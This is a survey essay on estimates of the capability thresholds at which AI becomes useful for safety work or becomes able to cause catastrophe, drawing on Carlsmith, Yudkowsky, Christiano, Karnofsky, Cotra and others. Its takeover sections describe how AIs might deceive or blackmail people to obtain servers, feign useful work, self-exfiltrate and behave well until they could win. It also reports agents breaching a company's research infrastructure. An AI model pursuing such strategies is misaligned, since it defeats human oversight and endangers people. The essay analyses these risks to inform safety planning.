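# Published estimates of where useful and catastrophe-capable AI thresholds lie

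## The two thresholds and the ways an estimate can state them

Estimates of AI capability thresholds describe how capable AI must become before it can do certain things. Two thresholds matter most to people who plan for the safety of advanced AI. The useful threshold is the level of capability at which AI can do work that decisively improves safety or transforms research. The danger threshold is the level at which AI could cause or carry out a catastrophe, such as taking power away from humanity, given the precautions in place. If the useful threshold is lower, AI between the two thresholds is strong enough to help a great deal but too weak to do catastrophic harm. Many plans for making AI safe depend on that range existing and lasting for a while.

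Most of these plans concern alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them. One plan, which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call "a leading proposal" in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), is to have AI agents do a growing share of alignment research as they become more capable. The hope is that people would then not have to work out alone how to align a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to *Alignment is not solved* (2026), researchers need only build a model that matches them at alignment research and that they trust to do it. They could still follow the model's work because alignment is their own field. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Much alignment research has no clear test of success, so even an AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could produce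 convincing safety assessments that contain serious errors.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, stated the range most clearly in his March 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. He calls it a "sweet spot" and sets two conditions for it. The most advanced AI systems must be capable enough to radically improve humanity's handling of the alignment problem, provided people can draw that ability out of them. Disempowering humanity must also not be an option for those systems, given people's countermeasures, which limit what an AI can do even if it has harmful aims.

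Carlsmith means improvement in what he calls security factors: the ability to develop more capable AI safely, to track and forecast the risks, and to hold development back when safety requires it. He uses "not an option" to mean that no attempt would have a non-trivial probability of success. An AI can meet that condition because the countermeasures are strong or because it does not act as an agent with plans of its own.

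This is a definition rather than an estimate, and it leaves out two quantities needed to locate the sweet spot. Carlsmith takes no position on how much computing power people would have to use before the improvement became radical, although a million copies of a model may be able to do things that a hundred copies could not. He also doesn't put a number on "non-trivial".

His second condition concerns what an AI is able to do, whatever its motives. In a slightly earlier essay on paths to safe superintelligence, Carlsmith used a broader notion, the "safety range", which runs up to the most powerful AI a developer can build and deploy safely by any means, including control over what the AI wants. A developer who was very good at shaping an AI's motives could in principle go past the danger threshold and still be within the safety range.

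Carlsmith calls that further region the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. He thinks anyone who builds superintelligence will likely have to enter this zone at some point, because countermeasures alone will probably not contain a superintelligent agent. AI could keep helping with safety there, but only if progress on its motives had kept pace. Humanity's exposure grows as the AI has more ways to take over, as each becomes easier, and as fewer AI systems would have to cooperate. Carlsmith thinks people arguing about AI risk too often go straight to the extreme case, in which takeover is easy by many routes. Danger increases gradually from the threshold, so two people who put the threshold at different levels may simply tolerate different chances that an AI takeover would succeed.

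### Why the edges move

The danger threshold, the upper edge of the range, depends on countermeasures as much as on the AI. Better cybersecurity makes it harder for a model to copy itself out of a company's servers or seize computers elsewhere, and monitoring makes it harder for the model to operate unseen. Fast diagnostics and vaccine production would limit the harm from an attack with an engineered pathogen. Each of these raises the threshold without any change to the AI. Carlsmith adds that AI labour can help build these countermeasures, and so widen the range while AI capabilities are within it. An estimate of the danger threshold is therefore incomplete without a list of the assumed precautions.

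An estimate also depends on whose precautions it assumes. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that every developer has its own danger line and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. The commenter also pointed out that the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be far more capable than what it would manage to deploy safely in practice. Carlsmith replied that he had left out such complications, many of which he had listed in his earlier essay, to keep the model simple. That seems a fair defence of the model, but an estimate that assumes a careful developer will still be too high for a careless one.

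The level of capability at which AI becomes useful depends on the use. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help people coordinate, for instance by negotiating and designing agreements, with less capability than alignment research requires. For alignment research, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) focuses on AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks involved at or above the level of top human experts. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* instead distinguishes automating a process that humans have designed from automating research, including the invention of ideas. On that account, AI could already run many safety processes, but it was doubtful whether it could do research.

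More recent evidence has started to make that distinction less clear. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents devised training methods to correct ten common alignment failures in a model, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' methods improved the model's scores on safety tests without making it less capable, and they outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The task was bounded and had scores to aim for, so the result puts AI past the useful threshold for one kind of alignment research but leaves open whether AI has passed it for the kinds that are hard to score.

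The range may also be empty. Carlsmith calls this the "no sweet spot" view, in which AI can already disempower humanity, despite the countermeasures, by the time it can radically improve safety. He notes that the danger threshold might even come first. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* similarly argues that AI-assisted research is unlikely to be both safe and much faster than research today, because people will find it hard to get useful work out of misaligned AI while preventing unwanted actions.

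Carlsmith gives an argument on the other side in his later essay. He expects any AI capable of causing a loss of control to also be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem itself to ensure that its successors shared its aims. If so, someone will probably have had AI good enough for that research for at least some period before control was lost. This is a reason to think that the useful threshold is no higher than the danger threshold, but it doesn't show how large the gap between them is, and AI could still reach both at nearly the same time.

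Even if there is some range between the thresholds, AI may cross it too quickly for people to use it. How long the range lasts depends on its width, how fast AI is improving and how much people can slow that improvement. Carlsmith therefore considers the range a natural place to use whatever ability people have to slow down, because a pause before it gives them more time but little AI help, and a pause after it means working beside systems that could already take over. He does not think the case is conclusive. Earlier restraint might make later restraint easier by giving people practice and institutions, and there is reason to doubt that people who plan to race to the brink and stop at the last second would manage to stop.

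### Units of measurement

So far "capability" has meant a single quantity that rises over time. This is a simplification, and Carlsmith warns in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that it can mislead. Even with this simplification, an estimate needs a unit. Published estimates use five main ones: the human role that AI could fill, the length of task it can complete, how much it speeds up work or progress, the effective compute that went into it, and the calendar date when it will arrive.

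A threshold stated as a human role, such as "as good as the best alignment researchers", is the easiest to picture. The role is very often that of AI researcher, because AI that can do that job can help build its own successors. AI R&D automation means AI doing the work of building better AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and counts any use of AI for part of it as automation. This automation bears on both thresholds because it can speed up both safety research and the approach of dangerous capabilities.

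Whether AI can fill a researcher's role does not directly determine how much it speeds up research. AI might do nine-tenths of a researcher's tasks, making the person who does the rest far more productive, and still be unable to fill the role. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, raised this point in a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's argument did not account for the possibility of large acceleration before full automation.

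A threshold stated as a task length looks more exact. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Chan and colleagues cite a model that succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take expert programmers 70 minutes. Models have since gone far beyond that, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. A score on test tasks also doesn't settle how much faster real work gets because, as Chan and colleagues point out, fitting AI into a workplace brings frictions that a test leaves out.

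Uplift and acceleration are two kinds of speed-up that are easy to confuse. Uplift is how many times faster a worker works with AI than without it. Acceleration is how many times faster AI capabilities as a whole are improving than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's central estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

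Uplift is larger than acceleration when progress also needs something besides labour. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked through the conversion, though he warns that some of his colleagues disagree with it. He began from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In his simplest model, code output has grown by a factor M, coding used to take a share β of a researcher's time, and AI speeds up nothing else. The uplift is then M^β, or about 2.8 when M = 8 and β = 0.5.

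However, AI research also uses computing power. Kwa adopts a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that the pace of research is roughly proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If compute stays fixed, an uplift of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

The result is sensitive to several of its inputs. Kwa chose β = 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With β = 0.3, the same formulas give an uplift of 1.9 and an acceleration of 1.4; with β = 0.7, they give 4.3 and 2.2. AI may also write longer code for the same purpose. Kwa's rough adjustment for this reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the uplift to about 2 in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code. A speed-up of 1.3 on everything other than coding would raise the original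 uplift from 2.8 to 3.2. The assumption about how well extra code can substitute for other research work matters little, since the uplift stays within about 3% of 2.8 over a wide range of values.

Effective compute, a measure of what goes into an AI, is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains a model with 100 units of computation, and its methods get three times as much out of each unit as last year's did, the effective compute is 300 units by last year's standard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute was growing more than tenfold a year, counting only pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data. It also estimates that effective compute grew 100,000-fold to a million-fold from the language model GPT-2 to GPT-4, and that better algorithms may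 have contributed a factor of 5 to 50 of that increase.

The adjustment for algorithms matters because a danger threshold stated in raw computation goes out of date. Carlsmith's 2026 essay cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years if the leader paused. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives published estimates ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. A tenfold disadvantage would last about two years at the slowest of these rates and less than seven months at the fastest.

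Algorithmic improvements can't be converted into computation at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain from a new training method as a function of the computation used, so the same method can be worth a different multiple in a small training run than in a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a breakdown of a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, in which changes whose value depends on scale supplied a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6 for changes that help equally at any scale. A threshold in effective compute therefore needs a stated reference scale, and gains measured in the largest training runs may not carry over to a small, secret one. Converting such a threshold into a role or a task length also requires an assumption about how performance in training translates into ability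 at work.

Public statements most often give a threshold as a calendar date, which is the least informative unit for capability. Chan and colleagues record that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". A date combines a view of what the AI must be able to do with a forecast of how fast AI will improve. People who agree on the threshold can therefore give dates years apart, and people who name the same year may not have the same capabilities in mind. The date of the danger threshold is even harder to forecast. If AI past the useful threshold speeds up AI research, that date depends partly on when AI became useful, and on whether people use it for safety work or to build its successor.

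## Arguments about how capable AI must be to make a decisive difference

The earliest estimates of the useful threshold relied on argument because there was little to measure. Writers each picked a job that would change humanity's prospects and reasoned about how capable AI must be to do it. They picked very different jobs, so their thresholds range from abilities no human team has to modest help with work people already do.

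### Pivotal acts and the empty range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set the highest bar. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he argues that only a "pivotal act" would be enough, meaning one large action that stops everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power needed. He argues that any AI with that much power could also kill everyone, so no AI could be above the useful threshold but below the danger threshold. He reaches this conclusion even though he would accept an AI that did the job with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

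Yudkowsky expects about five other actors to be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can, because chips are widely available and algorithms keep improving. He argues that a careful developer who builds only weak, harmless AI therefore achieves nothing, since a careless one will build strong, dangerous AI. The earlier estimates of how fast a developer with less computing power could catch up broadly support this timeline.

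Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that no particular act needs to be pivotal. Aligned AI could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use resources that a hostile AI would otherwise have used to grow. Carlsmith calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts", made up of many improvements by many people and AI systems. Christiano adds that pivotal acts are dangerous in themselves, since a company able to restrict the world's computers by force could also dictate to governments, and governments would see that. Yudkowsky's point still applies to the combined effect of the smaller contributions, which must protect the world from its least careful developer within the time limit.

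Yudkowsky also claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that would stop other developers, would be impossible without AI, and would need only an AI that is "passively safe", or too weak to do serious harm whatever its aims. He writes that people have looked for one and failed because none exists. The failed search is weak evidence, as few people had been looking. His other argument is stronger. If people can't work out how to do such an act themselves, the AI must be able to work out things they can't. But people may be unable to do it only because it would take them fifty years, and an AI that reasons no better than they do could be enough if it finished in one.

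Another premise is that an AI with useful abilities will also have dangerous ones. Yudkowsky compares this to an AI that can drive red cars and so can also drive blue ones. He adds that no developer can teach an AI to build nanotechnology by letting it fail cheaply and safely millions of times. Christiano thinks developers will instead train AI on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects that at first involve many people. He also thinks AI could become superhuman at research before it becomes superhuman at manipulating people, because developers will train it mainly for research and build tools for that purpose. He admits that it could go either way, which seems right, because the car analogy shows only that closely related skills come together, and the two disagree about how closely research and manipulation are related.

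Finally, Yudkowsky argues that people could not make a dangerous AI safe to use by checking its plans, because they could foresee all the effects of a plan only if the AI were weaker than they are in that domain. Christiano calls this probably wrong, because in almost every field of research it is much easier to verify a result than to produce it. For example, people can check a mathematical proof that they could never have found. This is less clear for alignment research, some of which depends on judgements that Bowkis and colleagues think people get systematically wrong, such as what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one. So Yudkowsky's premise fails for some useful work but is plausible for other work, such as parts of alignment research.

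Together, these premises make a fair case that no safe AI could perform certain feats, but they don't show that decisive help requires such a feat. MIRI's leaders have since changed plans. According to Carlsmith, as of early 2024 they thought humanity should first enhance human intelligence and then leave alignment to the smarter people this produces.

### Automating science

Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker and writer on AI, put the threshold at human level in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021). He describes AI that automates essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). It could be one system or a collection in which some AIs write papers, some judge them and others manage the rest. He considers PASTA narrower than artificial general intelligence, but thinks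 it would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

He argues that innovation depends on the number of human minds, which grows slowly. AI that could do every part of research could also find cheaper ways to make and run copies of itself, and those copies would have more ideas, including ideas for making still more copies. This loop could produce explosive progress even if no copy were cleverer than a human scientist. But the AI must be able to do essentially all of the research, because as long as people do some indispensable part, their number limits the pace.

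Karnofsky wanted to forecast when AI would transform the world, and his definition of PASTA doesn't specify how much it must speed up scientific and technological progress. He thought such systems might develop aims of their own and defeat humanity by outsmarting people, outnumbering them, hacking critical systems or developing weapons. Running in large numbers would make human-level AI both useful and dangerous, so PASTA could lie above both the useful and the catastrophe-capable thresholds.

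### The automated alignment researcher

A narrower target is AI that automates alignment research alone. In 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed what Carlsmith and others now call an "alignment MVP", or minimum viable product: AI good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help align its more capable successors. OpenAI adopted the idea in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" that OpenAI could scale up with vast computing power. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, and set a four-year goal for solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

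Leike explained the "human-level" target in an interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). He expected AI to be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, rather than a copy of a human researcher. He planned to hand over one type of task after another while people concentrated on the rest. If AI does a fraction f of the work and its share takes up none of people's time, each person's output grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Leike wanted f to reach 99% or 99.9%, for a hundredfold or thousandfold gain.

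This arithmetic leaves out the computing power that experiments need. In the formula that Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt, the pace of AI research grows in proportion to labour^0.55 if compute stays fixed. A hundredfold increase in labour would speed up research about 13-fold, and a thousandfold increase about 45-fold. The formula is a rough guess about AI research in general and is unreliable far outside the range of speed-ups seen so far. Still, it suggests that Leike's target would speed up research by much less than the headline figures unless computing power grew too.

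In a version of the empty-range argument, Filan suggested to Leike that an AI that can do original alignment research must be creative, must plan, and must understand misalignment very well, and that this combination already sounds dangerous. Leike replied that the order in which skills appear is an empirical question. He said developers can measure how well a model lies or copies itself off the company's servers, and compare that with how much it helps.

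Leike also thought the AI wouldn't need long-run goals. It could read a new paper and suggest the next experiment, and a larger process could combine many such small tasks. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment well requires a view of the whole project. Leike would supply that view in the AI's instructions and have people judge each suggestion right away, instead of training the AI on how the project turned out years later. This might make the AI less capable, but an AI used for internal research doesn't have to compete in a market as a product does.

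Carlsmith argues that there is reason to aim for a safe expert-level researcher however hard alignment is. Building one is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and people may be able to do it even if they can't build a safe superintelligence unaided.

The Superalignment programme never got far enough to test any of this. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned and publicly criticised the company's priorities, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He then joined Anthropic to pursue the same research goal.

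### OpenAI's intern and researcher goals

In October 2025, OpenAI set a broader target for automated research. Sam Altman said in a livestream that the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). The date for the AI researcher is now March 2028.

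OpenAI met the first goal on time. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced.

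By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work the company hands over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Even if an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, Leike's 99% would require 99 agent workdays for each human one. The intern is therefore well short of the automated researcher he had in mind.

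OpenAI's 2028 researcher is closer to it, but is meant to advance deep learning as well as alignment, under human supervision. OpenAI reasons that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. But by advancing deep learning, the system would also bring the danger threshold nearer. Leike argued in 2023 that if both fields received equal help, alignment would gain more because it is so much smaller. That depends on companies giving alignment its share of the computing power, and his own team's experience is a reason to doubt that they will.

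An incident in the summer of 2026 also gave some support to Yudkowsky's worry that useful and dangerous abilities arrive together. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one form of training on its newest models for two weeks. Although the incident was far from a catastrophe, agents that still needed frequent human help with research were able to break into the systems around them.

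### Smaller contributions

Christiano put the useful threshold lower than any of these targets. He expected AI to begin contributing in small ways, by proposing research ideas, finding problems with them and suggesting changes, well before it could double the pace of AI research. By the time it could do that, he expected it could also greatly speed up alignment research. He saw no special threshold at which AI can improve itself, because he expected it to get better at research gradually, as it would at other work. He also doubted that an AI able to build nanotechnology would appear without warning, because training favours models that do impressive things and slightly weaker models would already have done something nearly as impressive.

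In October 2026, METR estimated Anthropic's pace at about twice the earlier one, which suggests that AI is now near Christiano's marker. It is harder to tell whether alignment research has sped up as much, because so much of it isn't measured by a score.

Christiano argued that faster AI research doesn't lead straight to disaster when AI is also speeding up alignment research. He did not present this as a solution, and asked why AI would solve alignment if people can't. He granted that the move from weak to very strong AI might take only a few years, and that people might not agree on the danger even then. He also retracted a passing claim that AI would make human alignment research obsolete before AI had superhuman understanding of most of the world.

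If many modest contributions can add up, some of them may need less capability than alignment research does. Besides coordination, Carlsmith points to forecasting, where developers can clearly score every prediction against what happens and use the scores to train and check an AI. In his later essay, he also worries less about checking AI's work on cybersecurity, or on monitoring who is using large amounts of computing power, than about checking conceptual alignment research. Easy checking lets developers train the ability a task requires, and trust the results, sooner, although it doesn't strictly lower the ability required.

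The weakness of these lower bars is that they depend on what people do with the help. Forecasts and draft treaties do nothing unless governments and companies act on them. Yudkowsky had already dismissed using AI to improve public debate, because it would not stop a careless developer from building something lethal a few months later. Christiano thinks political restraint is more likely than Yudkowsky does, but he also sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way.

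### Quantity or quality

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the missing work is too much for people to do in the time available or too hard for them to do at all. If human experts could do it given enough time, then enough expert-level AI could do it too, and the useful threshold is no higher than expert level. If no amount of expert-level work would be enough, useful AI has to be better than the best humans, and it is much harder to believe that such an AI could not also take over. Carlsmith takes this second possibility seriously. In that case, people would have to forgo superintelligence or find a way to enhance human researchers.

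Yudkowsky favours quality over quantity less firmly than his conclusion suggests. He writes that none of the difficulties he lists would be impossible for people with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Many AIs might do a century of work quickly, but they can't retry after a system fails and kills everyone. Christiano agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but replies that researchers can learn a lot from earlier experiments and failures. They therefore disagree about how much safe experiments on weaker AI reveal about stronger AI, and extra labour helps only to the extent that those experiments are informative.

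Once people have chosen what to measure, AI can achieve a lot through cheap repeated attempts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on correcting alignment failures, in which 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The AI agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one, after about six hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. However, the researchers got one attempt each, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so the experiment is a poor test of whether agents or people have better ideas.

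Extra labour may be worth much less on tasks without a score. Copies of one model share their weights, data and training, so Bowkis and colleagues expect their mistakes to be correlated. They also expect training on human approval to leave behind the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. The average of n equally reliable judgements whose errors have correlation ρ is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judgements. If ρ were 0.1, a thousand copies would be about as accurate as ten independent reviewers, and a million copies would be hardly any better.

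Carlsmith hopes to get around this problem by using AI first for empirical research that people can check, with much of that research aimed at finding better ways to check the rest. If that works, large numbers of expert-level AIs may be enough even for the parts of alignment that have no score. Otherwise, human judgement will still limit how far anyone can trust the result, however many AI researchers a company runs.

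## Arguments about how capable AI must be to cause a catastrophe

Some writers think AIs no cleverer than people could take control if there were enough of them, while others think only superintelligence would be decisive. Still others focus less on intelligence than on whether AI could survive without human labour, or on how much people let it control.

### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky thinks human-level AI could overthrow humanity as well as automate science. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines AI that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He assumes, without asking why, that many such AIs work together against people, and argues that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

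He estimates the number of copies by comparing the computation needed to train an AI with the computation needed to run it. Using figures based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training takes about 10^30 FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for one year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. If training took only three months, the same hardware could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

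Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the same total computation would run only about 30 million copies for a year, although he notes that using all of the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his own do. The calculation also assumes that each copy does the work of one human worker. If an AI needed ten attempts to match one human attempt, it would take ten copies to do one worker's work.

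The first copies of an AI could earn money to rent more hardware, and could find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks this could increase their numbers to billions and give them an economy at least as large as the human one.

People could still switch off the servers, so the AIs would first need a base safe from shutdown. They might deceive or blackmail people into renting servers for them, make a deal with a government, or use a company's computers for something else while pretending to do useful work. From that base they could build robots, develop weapons and break into computer systems until they could overpower everyone else. Until then most of them would behave well, much as people planning a revolution avoid attacks that are sure to fail. Rivalry between companies or countries would not protect people if the AIs on every side were cooperating with each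 other.

Keeping the number of AIs small might not prevent a catastrophe. Karnofsky describes a world with few AIs using a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that broke into enough servers could copy itself, earn money and acquire more servers.

The weakest step in this argument is the inference that AIs would be powerful because they are numerous. To rival humanity's workforce, they would have to number in the billions, and they would need factories as well as chips. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that if the number of workers grows much faster than the stock of factories, roads and other equipment, each extra worker adds less. The same reasoning applies to AI workers, which makes it harder for AIs to outproduce humanity in robots and weapons. It matters less for hacking or blackmail, which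 need little equipment.

### The cost of staying safe

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also writes about AI risk, thinks human-level AI could cause an existential catastrophe but would find it hard. An escaped AI that tried to become a leading AI developer would need enormous computing power and a large organisation, and would have to keep both secret. An AI hiding inside an existing company would face people who had far more physical power and might be looking for it. It could succeed only if it knew much more than they did about what was happening. He and Karnofsky are partly picturing different situations. Karnofsky's AIs may already work throughout the economy and rebel together, while Cotton-Barratt's have to build up power from very little.

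Cotton-Barratt estimates the "safety tax", which is how much developers must invest in safety, compared with capabilities, to stay safe. He thinks the tax is low for AI about as clever as people, highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent AI, and lower again for strong superintelligence.

The middle period is the worst because AI may have automated some fields of research but not others. Before then, people set the pace in every field, so no field can get too far ahead. Afterwards, AI can do every kind of research well, and people can choose how to divide its effort. In between, capabilities research could get far ahead of safety research. The reverse could also happen, but Cotton-Barratt thinks that is less likely because capabilities are easier to measure and safety work may need philosophical judgement that AI acquires late.

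He expects the tax to fall afterwards because researchers, human or AI, will have worked out general methods for aligning AI and had a lot of practice. People would also understand the danger better, so they would find it easier to agree on precautions.

Suppose, for illustration, that staying safe took 5% of a developer's effort at human level, 40% at moderate superintelligence and 10% at strong superintelligence. A developer that always devoted 20% to safety would be safe at human level and at strong superintelligence, but not at moderate superintelligence. It would cross the danger threshold when the required share first rose above 20%, and a developer that devoted more would cross it later.

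The expected fall at the end is the most doubtful part. It depends on alignment research succeeding during the most dangerous period, and on AI acquiring the judgement this research needs. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's post put the chance that superintelligence would have such judgement by default at 30% to 40%, even if it were trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt is not very confident in the overall picture, and offered it partly to get people to say where they think the peak lies.

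### Superintelligence as an upper limit

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. They think it would have aims nobody intended, and that people could not stop it from pursuing them. Only the second claim bears on the danger threshold. That claim doesn't require predicting what the AI would do, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing how.

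The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier described a more specific route, which Karnofsky summarises. An AI does its own AI research until it is vastly more capable. It can then hack into software around the world, manipulate people, earn great wealth and develop powerful weapons that are quick and cheap to build. It also plans well enough to avoid making any attempt that people could detect and stop.

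If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the danger threshold can't be higher than superintelligence but could be much lower, so their argument is compatible with Karnofsky's. It is also compatible with Cotton-Barratt's belief that strong superintelligence may need less spending on safety. He expects better alignment to make such a system safe and doesn't assume it would be too weak to take over.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, doubt that it can surpass people so completely. In a guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two skills a takeover might require: forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think teams of good forecasters with simple tools can already predict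 events almost as well as the available data allows, so computation would not give AI the decisive advantage it does in chess.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of their tools, including AI, and not because of their biology. But even if they are right about both forecasting and persuasion, an AI might still be able to break into computers or develop weapons without being unusually persuasive.

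Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that AI usually takes years to go from first managing a task to far surpassing people at it, which would give people some warning. That warning may not be enough, because Karnofsky's comparison with revolutions suggests that AIs could behave well until they had a good chance of winning.

### Doing without human labour

An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to maintain its power supply would soon shut down. In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a milestone that AI would reach when it no longer needed people to keep running. She calls it a self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them. If every human suddenly died, these AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. To do so, they would have to repair their equipment, mine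 quartz, turn it into chips, build new power plants and eventually invent technology that people don't have.

AI was clearly not capable of all this in January 2026, but Cotra thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Companies would also have to build the robots and hand over the work. She expected them to do this quickly because automation would make production faster and cheaper.

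In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. He argues that robots' hands are much less capable than human hands, and that robots break down often and are expensive to repair. He thinks that even with a good prototype, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots.

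Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed, because workers never write down much of what they know. He suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these workers' tasks because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent AI would learn faster by trial and error. She thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, and that AI might do without robots by designing tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that clever enough AI would probably find a way around these obstacles, so his objections are mainly about how long that would take.

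Human extinction requires AI to be self-sufficient, but some kinds of takeover do not. Cotra accepts that AI could control the world while people still did physical work for it. The number of people it needs may therefore matter more than whether it needs any. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions. If that fell to thousands or hundreds, coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace them, but he expects it would need tens of millions of people.

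Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out three further milestones. AI reaches "adequacy" in an industry when it could produce some output without people, "parity" when it would produce more alone than people would alone, and "supremacy" when it would produce more alone than people and AI would together. She applies these to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything needed to make and run AI, from chip factories to power plants. She says that at supremacy in production, every country would rely on a fully automated military and AI could trivially take over. This is well past bare self-sufficiency, and takeover could first become possible at a much lower level.

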